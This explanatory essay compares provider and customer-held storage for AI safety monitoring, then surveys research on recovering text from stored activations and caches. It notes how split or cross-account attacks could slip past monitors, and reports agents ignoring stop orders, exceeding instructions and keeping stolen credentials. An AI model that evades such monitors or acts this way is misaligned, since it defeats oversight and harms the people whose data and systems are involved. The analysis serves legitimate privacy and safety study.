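Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the new models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. She says this is because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That claim is too broad, since the GDPR allows storage under certain conditions. Anthropic made a milder claim after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, saying that many of them, especially in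 regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention".

Anthropic also said the firms generally understood why retention helps security. They objected mostly to who held the data and who could read it. When Anthropic changed course on 1 September, it also let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until its new customer-held storage system was ready.

### Who cannot negotiate

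Anthropic had commercial reasons to listen. It earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes. The June rule stayed in force for subscribers without an enterprise contract. The new system is free, but people with personal accounts have no way to become eligible for it.

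The Times case divided people in much the same way. The preservation order and the 20 million logs covered consumer plans but not enterprise customers. Consumer users may well have had more intimate information at stake. Someone who asks about chest pain from a personal account, for example, gets less protection than a bank's marketing department on an enterprise plan. People in Europe whose conversations OpenAI no longer had to keep are a partial exception, and they did not have to negotiate individually for that protection.

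The patients whose names appear in the clinic's calendar have even less say, because they have no account with the provider and so cannot change a setting or ask for ZDR. They depend on whatever the clinic arranged. Deleting data by default would protect them without anyone having to negotiate for them.

### Evidence of harm

Deletion can also hurt users, because the same records can prove that a model harmed someone. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide needs to know what the chatbot wrote. If the provider deleted the conversation after 30 days, the family may not learn of it until the company has already destroyed the evidence against itself. The newspapers that accused OpenAI of deleting logs had a similar worry, though their interests were commercial.

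Supporters of deletion can answer that the user should decide. A user could keep a copy of a conversation, or ask the provider to preserve it, without the provider storing everyone else's. Once someone makes a specific complaint, a court can order the provider to keep the records of the accounts involved. Researchers need only a sample of conversations to estimate how often a model causes a certain kind of harm. OpenAI made a similar point when it offered the newspapers a sample of the chats it already kept, and the dispute ended up being largely about samples.

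This answer works fairly well for harms that a user notices in time. It works less well when a user has died, because the family may have no access to the account, and it fails for the victims of other users. If a criminal uses a model to help empty someone's bank account, the victim never had a copy of the chats, and the criminal will choose to delete them.

A random sample doesn't help that victim much either. If a provider kept a random 20 million of its 20 billion conversations, each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of being kept. If a criminal had spread an attack over 50 conversations, the chance that the sample included even one of them would be about 5%.

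## The case for storage the customer controls

Deleting records destroys evidence, and an archive at the provider exposes everyone whose words are in it. Both problems shrink if one company runs the monitor and another holds the records. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each began offering this arrangement to business customers. The customer stores its own conversations, the provider's software searches them for patterns across many requests, and nobody at the provider sees the text. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, said in the company's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

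The split suits the regulated firms that objected to the June rule, because sensitive documents stay with people who already have permission to read them. These firms also dislike having another company hold their data, because they then have to notify their customers and update contracts.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI gave much the same reason as Anthropic had given for the June rule, that some harm shows only across several interactions. It added the example of an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop. A monitor can detect this only if it has both the order and what the agent did next.

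On 22 September OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers. It also published an implementation guide, which a consultancy summarises in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Suppose the clinic has zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing, and its agent has just answered the patient's email. The process would then run roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check the exchange by itself, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
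2. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling policy happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the clinic's own cloud storage, on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems read the clinic's stored records together and look for signs of misuse, or of an agent that is exceeding its instructions.
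5. If they find something, the clinic gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The record expires after 30 days. The clinic must set up its storage so that it deletes nothing sooner.

OpenAI's staff do not see the text, even when the system has flagged it, unless the clinic chooses to show it to them, for example to appeal a suspension.

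Because the system stores only some exchanges, the archive is smaller than the one under Anthropic's June rule, which covered every prompt and output. But the monitor may also miss parts of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the sampling policy selected one exchange in ten at random. If an attacker spread a job over 20 innocent-looking requests, the system would store two of them on average, and the monitor would have at least two to compare only about 61% of the time. A classifier might refer some of the 20 anyway, but the case for keeping history rests on attacks whose separate steps give a classifier no reason to refer them.

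### What the customer's key protects

According to Convective, if a customer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the records. The wording suggests that OpenAI's key would be enough without this option, so customers who want to prevent that should turn it on.

OpenAI's help pages explain how such keys generally work in its products, and Private Safety Processing probably works similarly. The customer creates a master key in its own cloud account, and OpenAI says this key never enters OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's software generates a second key, encrypts the data with it, and has the customer's cloud service encrypt the second key with the master key. To read the data later, the software has the cloud service decrypt the second key. OpenAI needs permission to encrypt and decrypt with the master key, but doesn't need a copy of it.

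A monitor needs readable text at some point, so OpenAI's software must be able to decrypt the customer's records. A person who controls that software does not need a copy of the customer's key to read them. OpenAI's internal access controls stop an engineer from reading the same text as the monitor. OpenAI therefore went slightly too far in its August announcement when it reasoned that its staff cannot access the content because they have no copy of the key.

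The customer can still withdraw OpenAI's permission to use its key, after which nobody at OpenAI can open the stored records. The customer's cloud account can also log each use of the key, so the customer could see a burst of decryption at an unusual hour. But withdrawing the key would also stop the monitor from reading the records, and a provider that considers monitoring essential would probably respond by cutting off the customer's access to the model.

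OpenAI is working on stronger guarantees. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that tools such as confidential computing can protect data better than policy alone. But Tetali also names appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges.

### When OpenAI can still keep the content

A customer can lose ZDR. OpenAI reserves the right, on its data controls page, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer after notifying that customer in writing. It can then apply one of two other arrangements, Private Retention or Safety Retention.

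Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, also uses Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI stores the records on its own infrastructure. It may keep flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs, which automated systems can review. People may review them only if the law requires it. This protects a customer from curious employees about as well as ZDR does, but it gives weaker protection against a court order like the one in the New York Times case, because OpenAI has an archive that a court can make it produce.

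Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies or the customer's agreement, and have staff review it. OpenAI can impose this on a customer if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what the company calls "severe risk activity". The customer's other content keeps its existing protection. A false alarm could lead staff to read a harmless conversation. OpenAI's statement in August that staff do not get access to flagged content is therefore true under Private Safety Processing but not for every customer that has signed up for ZDR.

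If the clinic has signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum, it may legally keep sending patient data to the eligible endpoints under either arrangement, even though OpenAI retains some of it. But only three of OpenAI's endpoints support Private Retention and Safety Retention, and the dedicated endpoint for agents is not one of them. Anthropic's June rule was stricter for healthcare customers like this one.

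### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026, together with the interim offer of ZDR on Fable. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November that a public beta had opened twelve weeks after the announcement.

The interim offer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that it considered retention essential. For most of the autumn, some of its largest customers could use Fable without either the old archive or the new one. Anthropic may have judged that banks and hospitals were unlikely to misuse the model, which is reasonable, but someone else could misuse it with an API key stolen from one of them.

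Anthropic's new system stores a customer's inputs and outputs in the customer's own cloud account. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer sets the access policies, keeps the audit log and encrypts the data with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

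When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team can share it within the company without sharing the conversations. To see what happened, the team has to open the stored conversations separately.

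Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report that suits this kind of monitoring. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

According to Pogorelec, nobody uses the stored data to train models or classifiers. For customers on the new system, this closes the gap in Anthropic's June promise.

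When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, operates the safeguards, including the monitor, and the data never leaves that company's environment. The same company may then supply the storage, the service that holds the keys, and the computers that run the monitor. In that case, only account permissions separate the customer's part of the system from the monitor's. Anthropic replies that these customers already trust their cloud provider with their data. That is true of most large companies, but customers should understand that they are relying on that trust and not on physical separation.

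### The two systems compared

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Phased rollout since 22 September 2026 | Public beta since late November 2026 |
| What the system stores | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Inputs and outputs, analysed over a rolling window |
| Storage | Customer's Amazon S3 or Azure account | Customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud account; support for Microsoft Foundry is coming |
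| Keys | Customer-managed keys available | Customer-managed keys available |
| Retention period | 30 days, which the customer may not shorten | Customer's own retention policy |
| Who sees alerts | Customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer receives a Safety Case |
| Who reviews content | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | Customer |
| Exceptions | Suspected child abuse images; OpenAI can switch a customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention | Anthropic's general ZDR terms allow storage to comply with the law or combat misuse |
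| Eligible customers | API customers that OpenAI approves for ZDR | Organisations whose eligibility Anthropic confirms |
| Cost | Customer provides the storage | No charge from Anthropic; customer pays its cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and data transfer |

OpenAI does not let customers delete records early, because that would erase the history the monitor needs. The Stack reported in September that Anthropic's customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement did not give the length of its rolling window. If customers may choose any period, a cautious firm could set one so short that the monitor has little more data than under ordinary ZDR.

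Anthropic's exception for combating misuse is also broad, because the system's whole purpose is to catch misuse. The ZDR terms for Claude Code include the same exception. If it also applies under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the promise that no employee reads the data depends on Anthropic choosing not to use the exception.

### Whether this is zero retention

The name is accurate if it refers only to the provider, which under both systems stores no conversations once they have reached the customer's account. But the conversations still exist and, as Convective puts it, the retention has moved into storage that the customer owns.

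Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic differed in August only about how much raw content a provider needs besides the signal. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the vendor to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's view.

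Customer-held storage clearly improves privacy for a firm that would otherwise have to accept the June rule. It reduces privacy for a firm that had ordinary ZDR and kept no logs of its own, because up to 30 days of conversations now exist that would previously have disappeared. It is unclear how many firms really kept nothing. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, ZDR does not cover Azure customers' own application logs, stored chat histories or traces of prompts. A clinic's developers may well have turned on such logging to fix bugs and forgotten about it.

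When customers store their own records, no single break-in exposes everybody's chats. An intruder at OpenAI would find an index but no conversations, and an intruder at the clinic would find only the clinic's records. The clinic is probably much easier to break into than OpenAI, though, and companies often leak data through careless cloud storage settings. Encryption helps, because someone who copies the stored files without the keys can't read them.

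Customer storage would also change lawsuits. The newspapers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations from one company. If the customers had held those records, the newspapers would have had to pursue each customer separately, which would hardly have been worth it for a case about copying articles. But someone suing the clinic, perhaps the patient herself, could ask for records that would not exist under ordinary ZDR. If the agent had booked her for Thursday when she needed help at once, the stored exchange could help her prove it, but only if the system had selected it and she complained within 30 days.

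### The customer's new job

Whoever holds the records also has to handle the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams at regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue. Gogia likewise says that ZDR has moved the burden of forensic work without removing it.

The staff are likely to cost far more than the storage. A thousand long transcripts a day for 30 days come to about 12 GB of text, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. If a bank's staff and agents make 500,000 requests a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, the bank would get 500 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about ten people working full time. A system that looks for patterns and filters its own alerts should produce far fewer false alarms, but neither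 company gave a false-alarm rate in its announcement. At the same rate, a small clinic with 200 requests a day would get a false alarm about once every five days, but it may have no security team to review it.

Customers know their own business, which gives them a big advantage as reviewers. If a monitor flags a bank employee's request for code that exploits a software flaw, Anthropic's reviewer can only read the conversation and guess. The bank's security team can check whether it hired someone to test that system this week, or phone the employee. Anthropic built its system this way partly because customers asked for it. Companies have long watched for insiders who misuse their access, and many now want similar help watching their agents.

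OpenAI's system may make it harder for a customer to investigate. If opening a stored record takes both OpenAI's key and the customer's, the customer cannot open it alone. OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts using information in their own systems. Gogia cautions that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record for the enterprise and that OpenAI has not claimed it is one. A customer that wants to reconstruct what an agent did may therefore still need its own logs, which would recreate part of the archive that ZDR was meant to avoid.

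A false alarm can also force a customer to choose between privacy and access. OpenAI can act against an account based on an alert's category and severity, without knowing what the person wrote. The customer may appeal, and OpenAI says that sharing the content is voluntary, but an innocent customer may have no other way to clear itself. A law firm whose request about a client's fraud case was mistaken for fraud might be unable to share the conversation because it is privileged.

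Customer-controlled storage also makes it harder for the provider to learn from attacks. When the evidence of an attack is in a customer's account, and Anthropic may neither read it nor train a classifier on it, other customers can benefit from it only if the victim shares it. A company that has just suffered an embarrassing breach may not want to do that.

### When the customer is the problem

Under OpenAI's design, a dishonest customer cannot leave incriminating exchanges out of the log, because OpenAI's system selects the exchanges and writes the records. The customer controls the storage and could delete a record later, but OpenAI's index would still point to the missing record, so the deletion should be visible. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of an alert whether or not the customer cooperates, so it can suspend an account over the customer's objections.

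Anthropic sends its flags to the customer. This works well when someone has stolen the customer's key or an agent has misbehaved, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. But if the person reading the alerts is responsible for the attack, they learn how it was detected. Under its ordinary ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifier results so that it can enforce its usage policy. If it does the same here, it would still have some grounds to act on its own.

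But Anthropic relies mostly on choosing its customers. Organisations fill in a form on its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, so that the company can confirm their eligibility, and the page states that completing the form does not guarantee access. According to Anthropic's page on covered models, an organisation with ZDR remains under the 30-day rule unless it has received notice that it is eligible. Choosing customers is a sensible way to limit the danger, but the third position does not replace the first, because Anthropic still keeps the records of customers it has not approved, who may include the ones it has most reason to worry about.

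An attacker who divides the work between two customers' accounts could defeat both systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each list coordination across accounts as a threat they want to catch. But each customer's records are in separate storage, possibly under separate keys, and neither announcement explains how a monitor would compare the records of unrelated companies. The provider could compare the alerts, but this helps only if each half of the attack looks suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

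### Employees

People who use a model at work may have less privacy under customer-held storage than under the June rule, because the customer is their employer. An employee might ask Claude how to take leave for depression, or how to report a manager for fraud. Under the June rule, a reviewer at Anthropic might have read the question if a monitor had flagged it, but that reviewer would be a stranger with no interest in who asked. Under customer-held storage, the employer owns the storage, controls the keys and decides who may read the records. Many employees would much rather have a stranger read their questions than someone their employer chose.

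Both companies partly address this concern. Their monitors check for serious misuse, not unhappy employees, and a Safety Case contains no prompts, so an alert does not by itself show a manager what anyone asked. But the conversations are still in the employer's account, and neither company's announcement limits what the employer may do with them. Anthropic presents the customer's control over access as an advantage.

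Many employers could already read their staff's prompts through their own software, so the change matters most at firms that had chosen to keep nothing. Such a firm could copy the controls that Anthropic placed on its own reviewers in June, by limiting access to a small approved group and keeping an access log that nobody can alter, but its staff would have to trust it to do so. OpenAI's system may protect employees better, because if opening a record does take both keys, a manager could not browse the archive without OpenAI's help.

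## Whether stored activations reveal the original text

A provider that wants evidence for later investigations without storing anyone's words could save the activations and delete the text. It would then have no readable copy of the clinic patient's email, but it could still run a new probe on her case next month. Her privacy would depend on whether anyone could reconstruct the email from the activations. If the provider also keeps the text, saving the activations adds little risk, since it can regenerate them from the text.

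Since 2025, several research groups have shown that someone who has the activations for every token, together with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), can often recover the original text almost perfectly. A provider always has the weights of its own models. Some systems therefore protect text much less than they seem to. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes designs in which a user's device keeps the raw text, runs the first layers of a model, and sends only the activations to a remote server, on the assumption that nobody can recover the text from them.

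### Why different prompts produce different activations

The theoretical case comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Here the input is a prompt, and the output is the activation at the prompt's last token after the final layer. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

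- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, in which the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Some common components, such as the GELU function, qualify. The older ReLU function has a sharp corner and does not.
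- The developer draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, any two different prompts s and s′ have different last-token activations with probability one.

To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two activations, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², as a function of the weights θ. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. The weights that give both prompts the same activation therefore take up no volume, and a random draw has zero probability of picking them. A training step can stretch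 or bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without any, so training doesn't create such collisions either.

Mathematicians say such a result holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions exist but have probability zero, like a dart hitting one exact point on a board. Someone could build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model).

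A blogger who discussed *Language models are injective and hence invertible* described the immediate reaction as "this is nonsense" and suggested that the title might be misleading or deliberately provocative. Many components of a transformer do give the same output for different inputs, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. A component can merge some of the infinitely many vectors it could receive, but the possible prompts produce only finitely many vectors. For two prompts to become indistinguishable, they would have to produce exactly the vectors that the component merges.

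A better objection is that the theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to every layer and acknowledged that the guarantee for training is an idealisation that does not strictly hold in finite-precision arithmetic.

Rounding limits how much text a single activation can uniquely identify. In the illustrative model with a width of 8,192, one activation at 16 bits per number takes up 131,072 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a single activation has room to distinguish every possible prompt only up to about 7,700 tokens. There are far more possible transcripts of 100,000 tokens than possible final activations, so some transcripts must share one. This limit doesn't apply when a provider stores an activation for every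 token, because each 17-bit choice then has its own 131,072 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-token activations of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found none in any of the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi models they tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. They defined a collision as a distance below 0.000001. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then added every token in the vocabulary, in turn, to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. As von Strauss notes of his own similar test, 100,000 texts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so a search like this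 supports injectivity without proving it.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

An injective function can still be hard to reverse. Encryption with a given key never turns two different messages into the same ciphertext, but someone without the key can't read them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore developed a practical method, SIPIT, for recovering the input text from activations. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer.

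Suppose the provider has deleted the text "chest pain again", in which each word is one token, and kept the three activations from one layer. An attacker could recover the text as follows:

1. The first activation depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on one candidate token after another until the result matches the stored activation, which happens at "chest".
2. The second activation depends on "chest" and the second token. The attacker keeps "chest" fixed and tries candidates after it until "chest pain" matches.
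3. The attacker keeps "chest pain" fixed and tries candidates for the third position until "again" matches.

Recovering a text of T tokens this way takes at most T × V tests, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the three words need at most 384,000 tests. Trying every possible three-token text could take 128,000³ tests, or about 2 quadrillion.

If the provider stored activations for the whole task, the attacker could recover the rest of the agent transcript in the same way, including the names in the clinic's calendar and the model's guess about the patient's heart.

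In practice SIPIT needs far fewer tests than the maximum. It chooses which candidates to try first using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the activation. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 124 million parameters, using 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. An older gradient-based method recovered none of the prompts.

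SIPIT also worked on larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral 7B and all 50 from Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It took an average of 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) used SIPIT to recover their test prompts from three other small models, made by Meta, Alibaba and Google.

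Recovering text from Llama's activations takes about 55 seconds per token, so a clinic booking of 3,000 tokens would take about 46 hours on one graphics processor. That is too slow for reading millions of people's conversations, but fast enough for someone who wants to know about one patient or one planned merger.

Storing activations instead of text prevents casual snooping, because an employee who opens the file sees only numbers, but the provider could still recover the text if it decided to, or perhaps if a court ordered it to. This modest protection would also be expensive, since even one layer of activations takes up about 4,000 times as much space as the text.

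### Long medical and coding prompts

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested much longer texts and considered two kinds of attacker. The first, which is particularly relevant to safety monitoring, is an outside auditor whom a provider allows to read activations to check for misbehaviour, and who secretly keeps a copy. The second is a server that runs some of the layers in a model split between several computers. Both save the activations they receive and try to recover the text later, without interfering with the model or the user.

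Dong and colleagues developed two attacks that require the model's weights. In both, the attacker starts with arbitrary values for the embeddings of the missing text, runs them through the model, and adjusts them until the resulting activations match the stored ones. The attacker then replaces each adjusted embedding with the token whose real embedding is most similar. Unlike SIPIT, these attacks work on all token positions at once.

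The simpler attack adjusts the embeddings directly and works well on early layers, but at deeper layers the gradients become so large that the search gets stuck. The other attack, Token Basis Selection, builds each embedding as a mixture of a fixed set of vectors. For Llama 3 8B, the attacker adjusts about 4,000 numbers per token, rather than the more than 120,000 needed to give every token in the vocabulary its own weight. The search then stays stable even in deep layers.

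The experiments used six main models, including Llama models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters and two Qwen models with about 7 billion. The texts came from two collections of medical and mental health messages and two of programming problems. Each attempt received an F1 score out of 100 that combines the share of recovered tokens that were correct with the share of original tokens that the attack found.

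The attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 of 86.9. With the best settings, its F1 averaged about 97 on the longest medical and mental health prompts and between 92 and 95 on the coding prompts. It also recovered a 384-token message about a family dispute over children, with some stray symbols and errors such as "boyfriend" for "friend", but a reader could follow almost all of it.

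The attack did not reproduce any of the longest Llama prompts perfectly. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming, it perfectly reproduced 64% of the longest prompts from one of the coding collections. Dong and colleagues suspect that a difference in how Qwen computes attention makes its activations easier to invert, but they did not test this.

These attacks worked less well on deeper layers. On Llama 2, the simpler attack recovered 53% of short prompts exactly from the second layer, while Token Basis Selection recovered only 4% exactly from the last of the 32 layers. The difficulty seems to come from the method of search rather than from a loss of the text, because SIPIT took only slightly longer on GPT-2's deeper layers than on its early ones.

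### Which words are hardest to recover

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski studied in more detail how such searches fail. They tried to recover only the first ten tokens of web pages from the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Small. Like SIPIT, their method works one position at a time. It adjusts an embedding until the resulting activation matches the stored one, then compares the nearest real tokens and picks one.

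With its standard settings, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts without an error. With a longer search and up to 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. For most of the earlier errors, the right token was on a longer list of candidates. If errors at different positions were independent, a 66.9% success rate over ten tokens would mean getting about 96% of individual tokens right. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods, and was about 27 times as fast as the standard version of the other method.

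The method mostly failed on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. These tokens have very similar embeddings, so a small error can lead to the wrong one. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the method recovered them more reliably. These failures therefore do little to protect privacy, because an attacker could miss every "the" and still recover a patient's name, medicine and dose.

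An attacker can also check the recovered text without seeing the original, by running it through the model again. If every token is correct, this reproduces the stored activations almost exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch grows, and by the end of a ten-token prompt it was about ten billion times as large as for a correct recovery.

Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer activations and the original text as equally sensitive. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that storing them should carry the same data-protection obligations as storing prompts, though that depends on law as well as mathematics.

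### Key/value caches

The key/value cache matters more in practice than other activations because providers already store it. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of recovering text from caches. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a random sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

One simple attack uses algebra to recover text from a model's cached keys. The model computes each key by multiplying a token's activation by a matrix of weights, so someone who knows the matrix can sometimes reverse the multiplication. In the first layer, this gives the token's embedding, which the attacker can look up to identify the token. The attack recovered text almost perfectly from the first layer of the original LLaMA 7B. It usually fails on newer models, where groups of attention heads share keys and values, because the smaller cache doesn't contain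 enough numbers to reverse the calculation. It also fails on deeper layers, where each activation already mixes information from several tokens.

The collision attack avoids both problems. Like SIPIT, it tries candidate tokens one position at a time, but it compares their keys and values with the stored ones. It starts with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and stops when one candidate is much closer to the stored cache than the others in its batch. An attacker who could first study how known texts affect the cache recovered almost all of the text from a single layer in all five models whose exact weights the attacker had. Average similarity to the original was at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

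The last attack, which needs no search, loads the whole stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The model's answers had an average similarity of 0.58 to the original text, so the attacker often got the gist without the exact wording.

Storing tensors instead of tokens therefore gives OpenAI's cache little protection against someone who has the model's weights. The cache is protected mainly by encryption and the 24-hour limit. Luo and colleagues argue that many providers leave their caches unencrypted because encrypting so much data would slow the model down.

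Luo and colleagues also propose a faster defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and shuffles its entries in a new random order for each block. In their tests, all three attacks recovered only noise from the scrambled cache. The defence did not make the model less accurate, and mostly added less than 1% to its response time. It could protect a cache from a thief or from the cloud company that stores it, but not from the provider, which holds the secret matrices and can undo the scrambling.

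### Storing one vector for a whole text

A provider could store much less by keeping one activation per conversation instead of one per token. This might be the activation at the last token or an average over all tokens. Some probes need only this one activation.

The injectivity theorem applies to the last-token activation, so in principle that one vector identifies the whole prompt, within the limits of rounding. But nobody has an efficient exact method for recovering a long text from it. SIPIT works because it can check each token before moving on to the next. With only the final activation, an attacker can check only complete texts, and there are far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues leave this problem to future work. For now, keeping only the last activation probably protects a long conversation much better than keeping all of them.

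The closest evidence on averaged activations comes from sentence embeddings, which search engines and similar systems use to compare texts by meaning. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole passage, often an average of the activations at its tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski trace attacks on these embeddings back to 2020, when Song and Raghunathan showed that the embeddings expose sensitive attributes of the text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a model that guesses the text and repeatedly improves the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. Li and colleagues trained a model to generate coherent text from a single embedding. These attacks usually recover only approximate text, but an approximate copy of a medical message can still be embarrassing.

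That evidence may not carry over to the averages a safety team would store. Developers train sentence embeddings to preserve a text's meaning, while a chatbot's activations serve to predict the next token. According to Dong and colleagues, earlier attacks on embeddings also used models with at most 110 million parameters and texts of at most 422 tokens. None of the activation studies described here tried to recover a conversation from the average of a large chatbot's activations. An average over 50,000 tokens surely loses most of the exact words, but it might still show that the conversation was about cancer.

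A provider could compress an activation further by keeping only the probe's score. Nobody can reconstruct an email from a single number, but the score can still reveal something about the email's author.

### Attackers without the weights

The attacks work much less well for someone who steals an archive of activations but not the model. When Luo and colleagues used the weights of the original LLaMA 7B to read a cache from LLaMA 2 7B, average similarity stayed below 0.1. The collision attack did much better when the target was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the attacker had only the public original. With prior knowledge of how the cache behaves, the attack reached a similarity of 0.89 from the first layer and 0.76 from the last, but only 0.26 from the middle.

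Dong and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they used the public Llama 3 to attack a version fine-tuned for medicine. The attack's F1 score on mental health messages was 32, compared with more than 90 when they had the exact weights. Training the public model to match the target's activations raised the score to 43.

Another attack doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker sends the target model thousands of known texts, collects the activations, and trains a separate language model to translate activations back into text. With about 9,500 general training examples, this attack reached an F1 of 91 on mental health messages from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It reached only 60 on coding prompts, which were less like the training examples. Its errors are also harder to notice, because the translated text reads naturally even when whole sentences are missing.

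To collect those training examples, an attacker needs to get activations for texts they choose. Ordinary customers of OpenAI or Anthropic receive only text, so they can't carry out this attack. An outside auditor with access to activations might be able to, and the provider's own staff certainly could.

Keeping the weights secret therefore gives an archive some protection against outsiders, but that protection could disappear later. If someone copies the activations this year and the weights leak in three years, the conversations become readable then, even if the provider has deleted its own copy in the meantime. For the same reason, a provider should delete all stored activations from customers' conversations with a retired model before publishing its weights.

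### Rounding and noise

A provider might round activations before storing them, if only to save space. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size of the archive. Whether rounding also hides the text depends on how far apart different prompts' activations are.

Suppose the two closest activations in a set are a distance m apart, and the provider rounds each of their d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ. Each number moves by at most δ/2, so each activation moves by at most √d × δ/2. Two activations can become identical only if their combined movement, which is at most √d × δ, covers the distance between them. They therefore stay distinct if δ is smaller than m/√d. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so any δ smaller than m/64 is enough.

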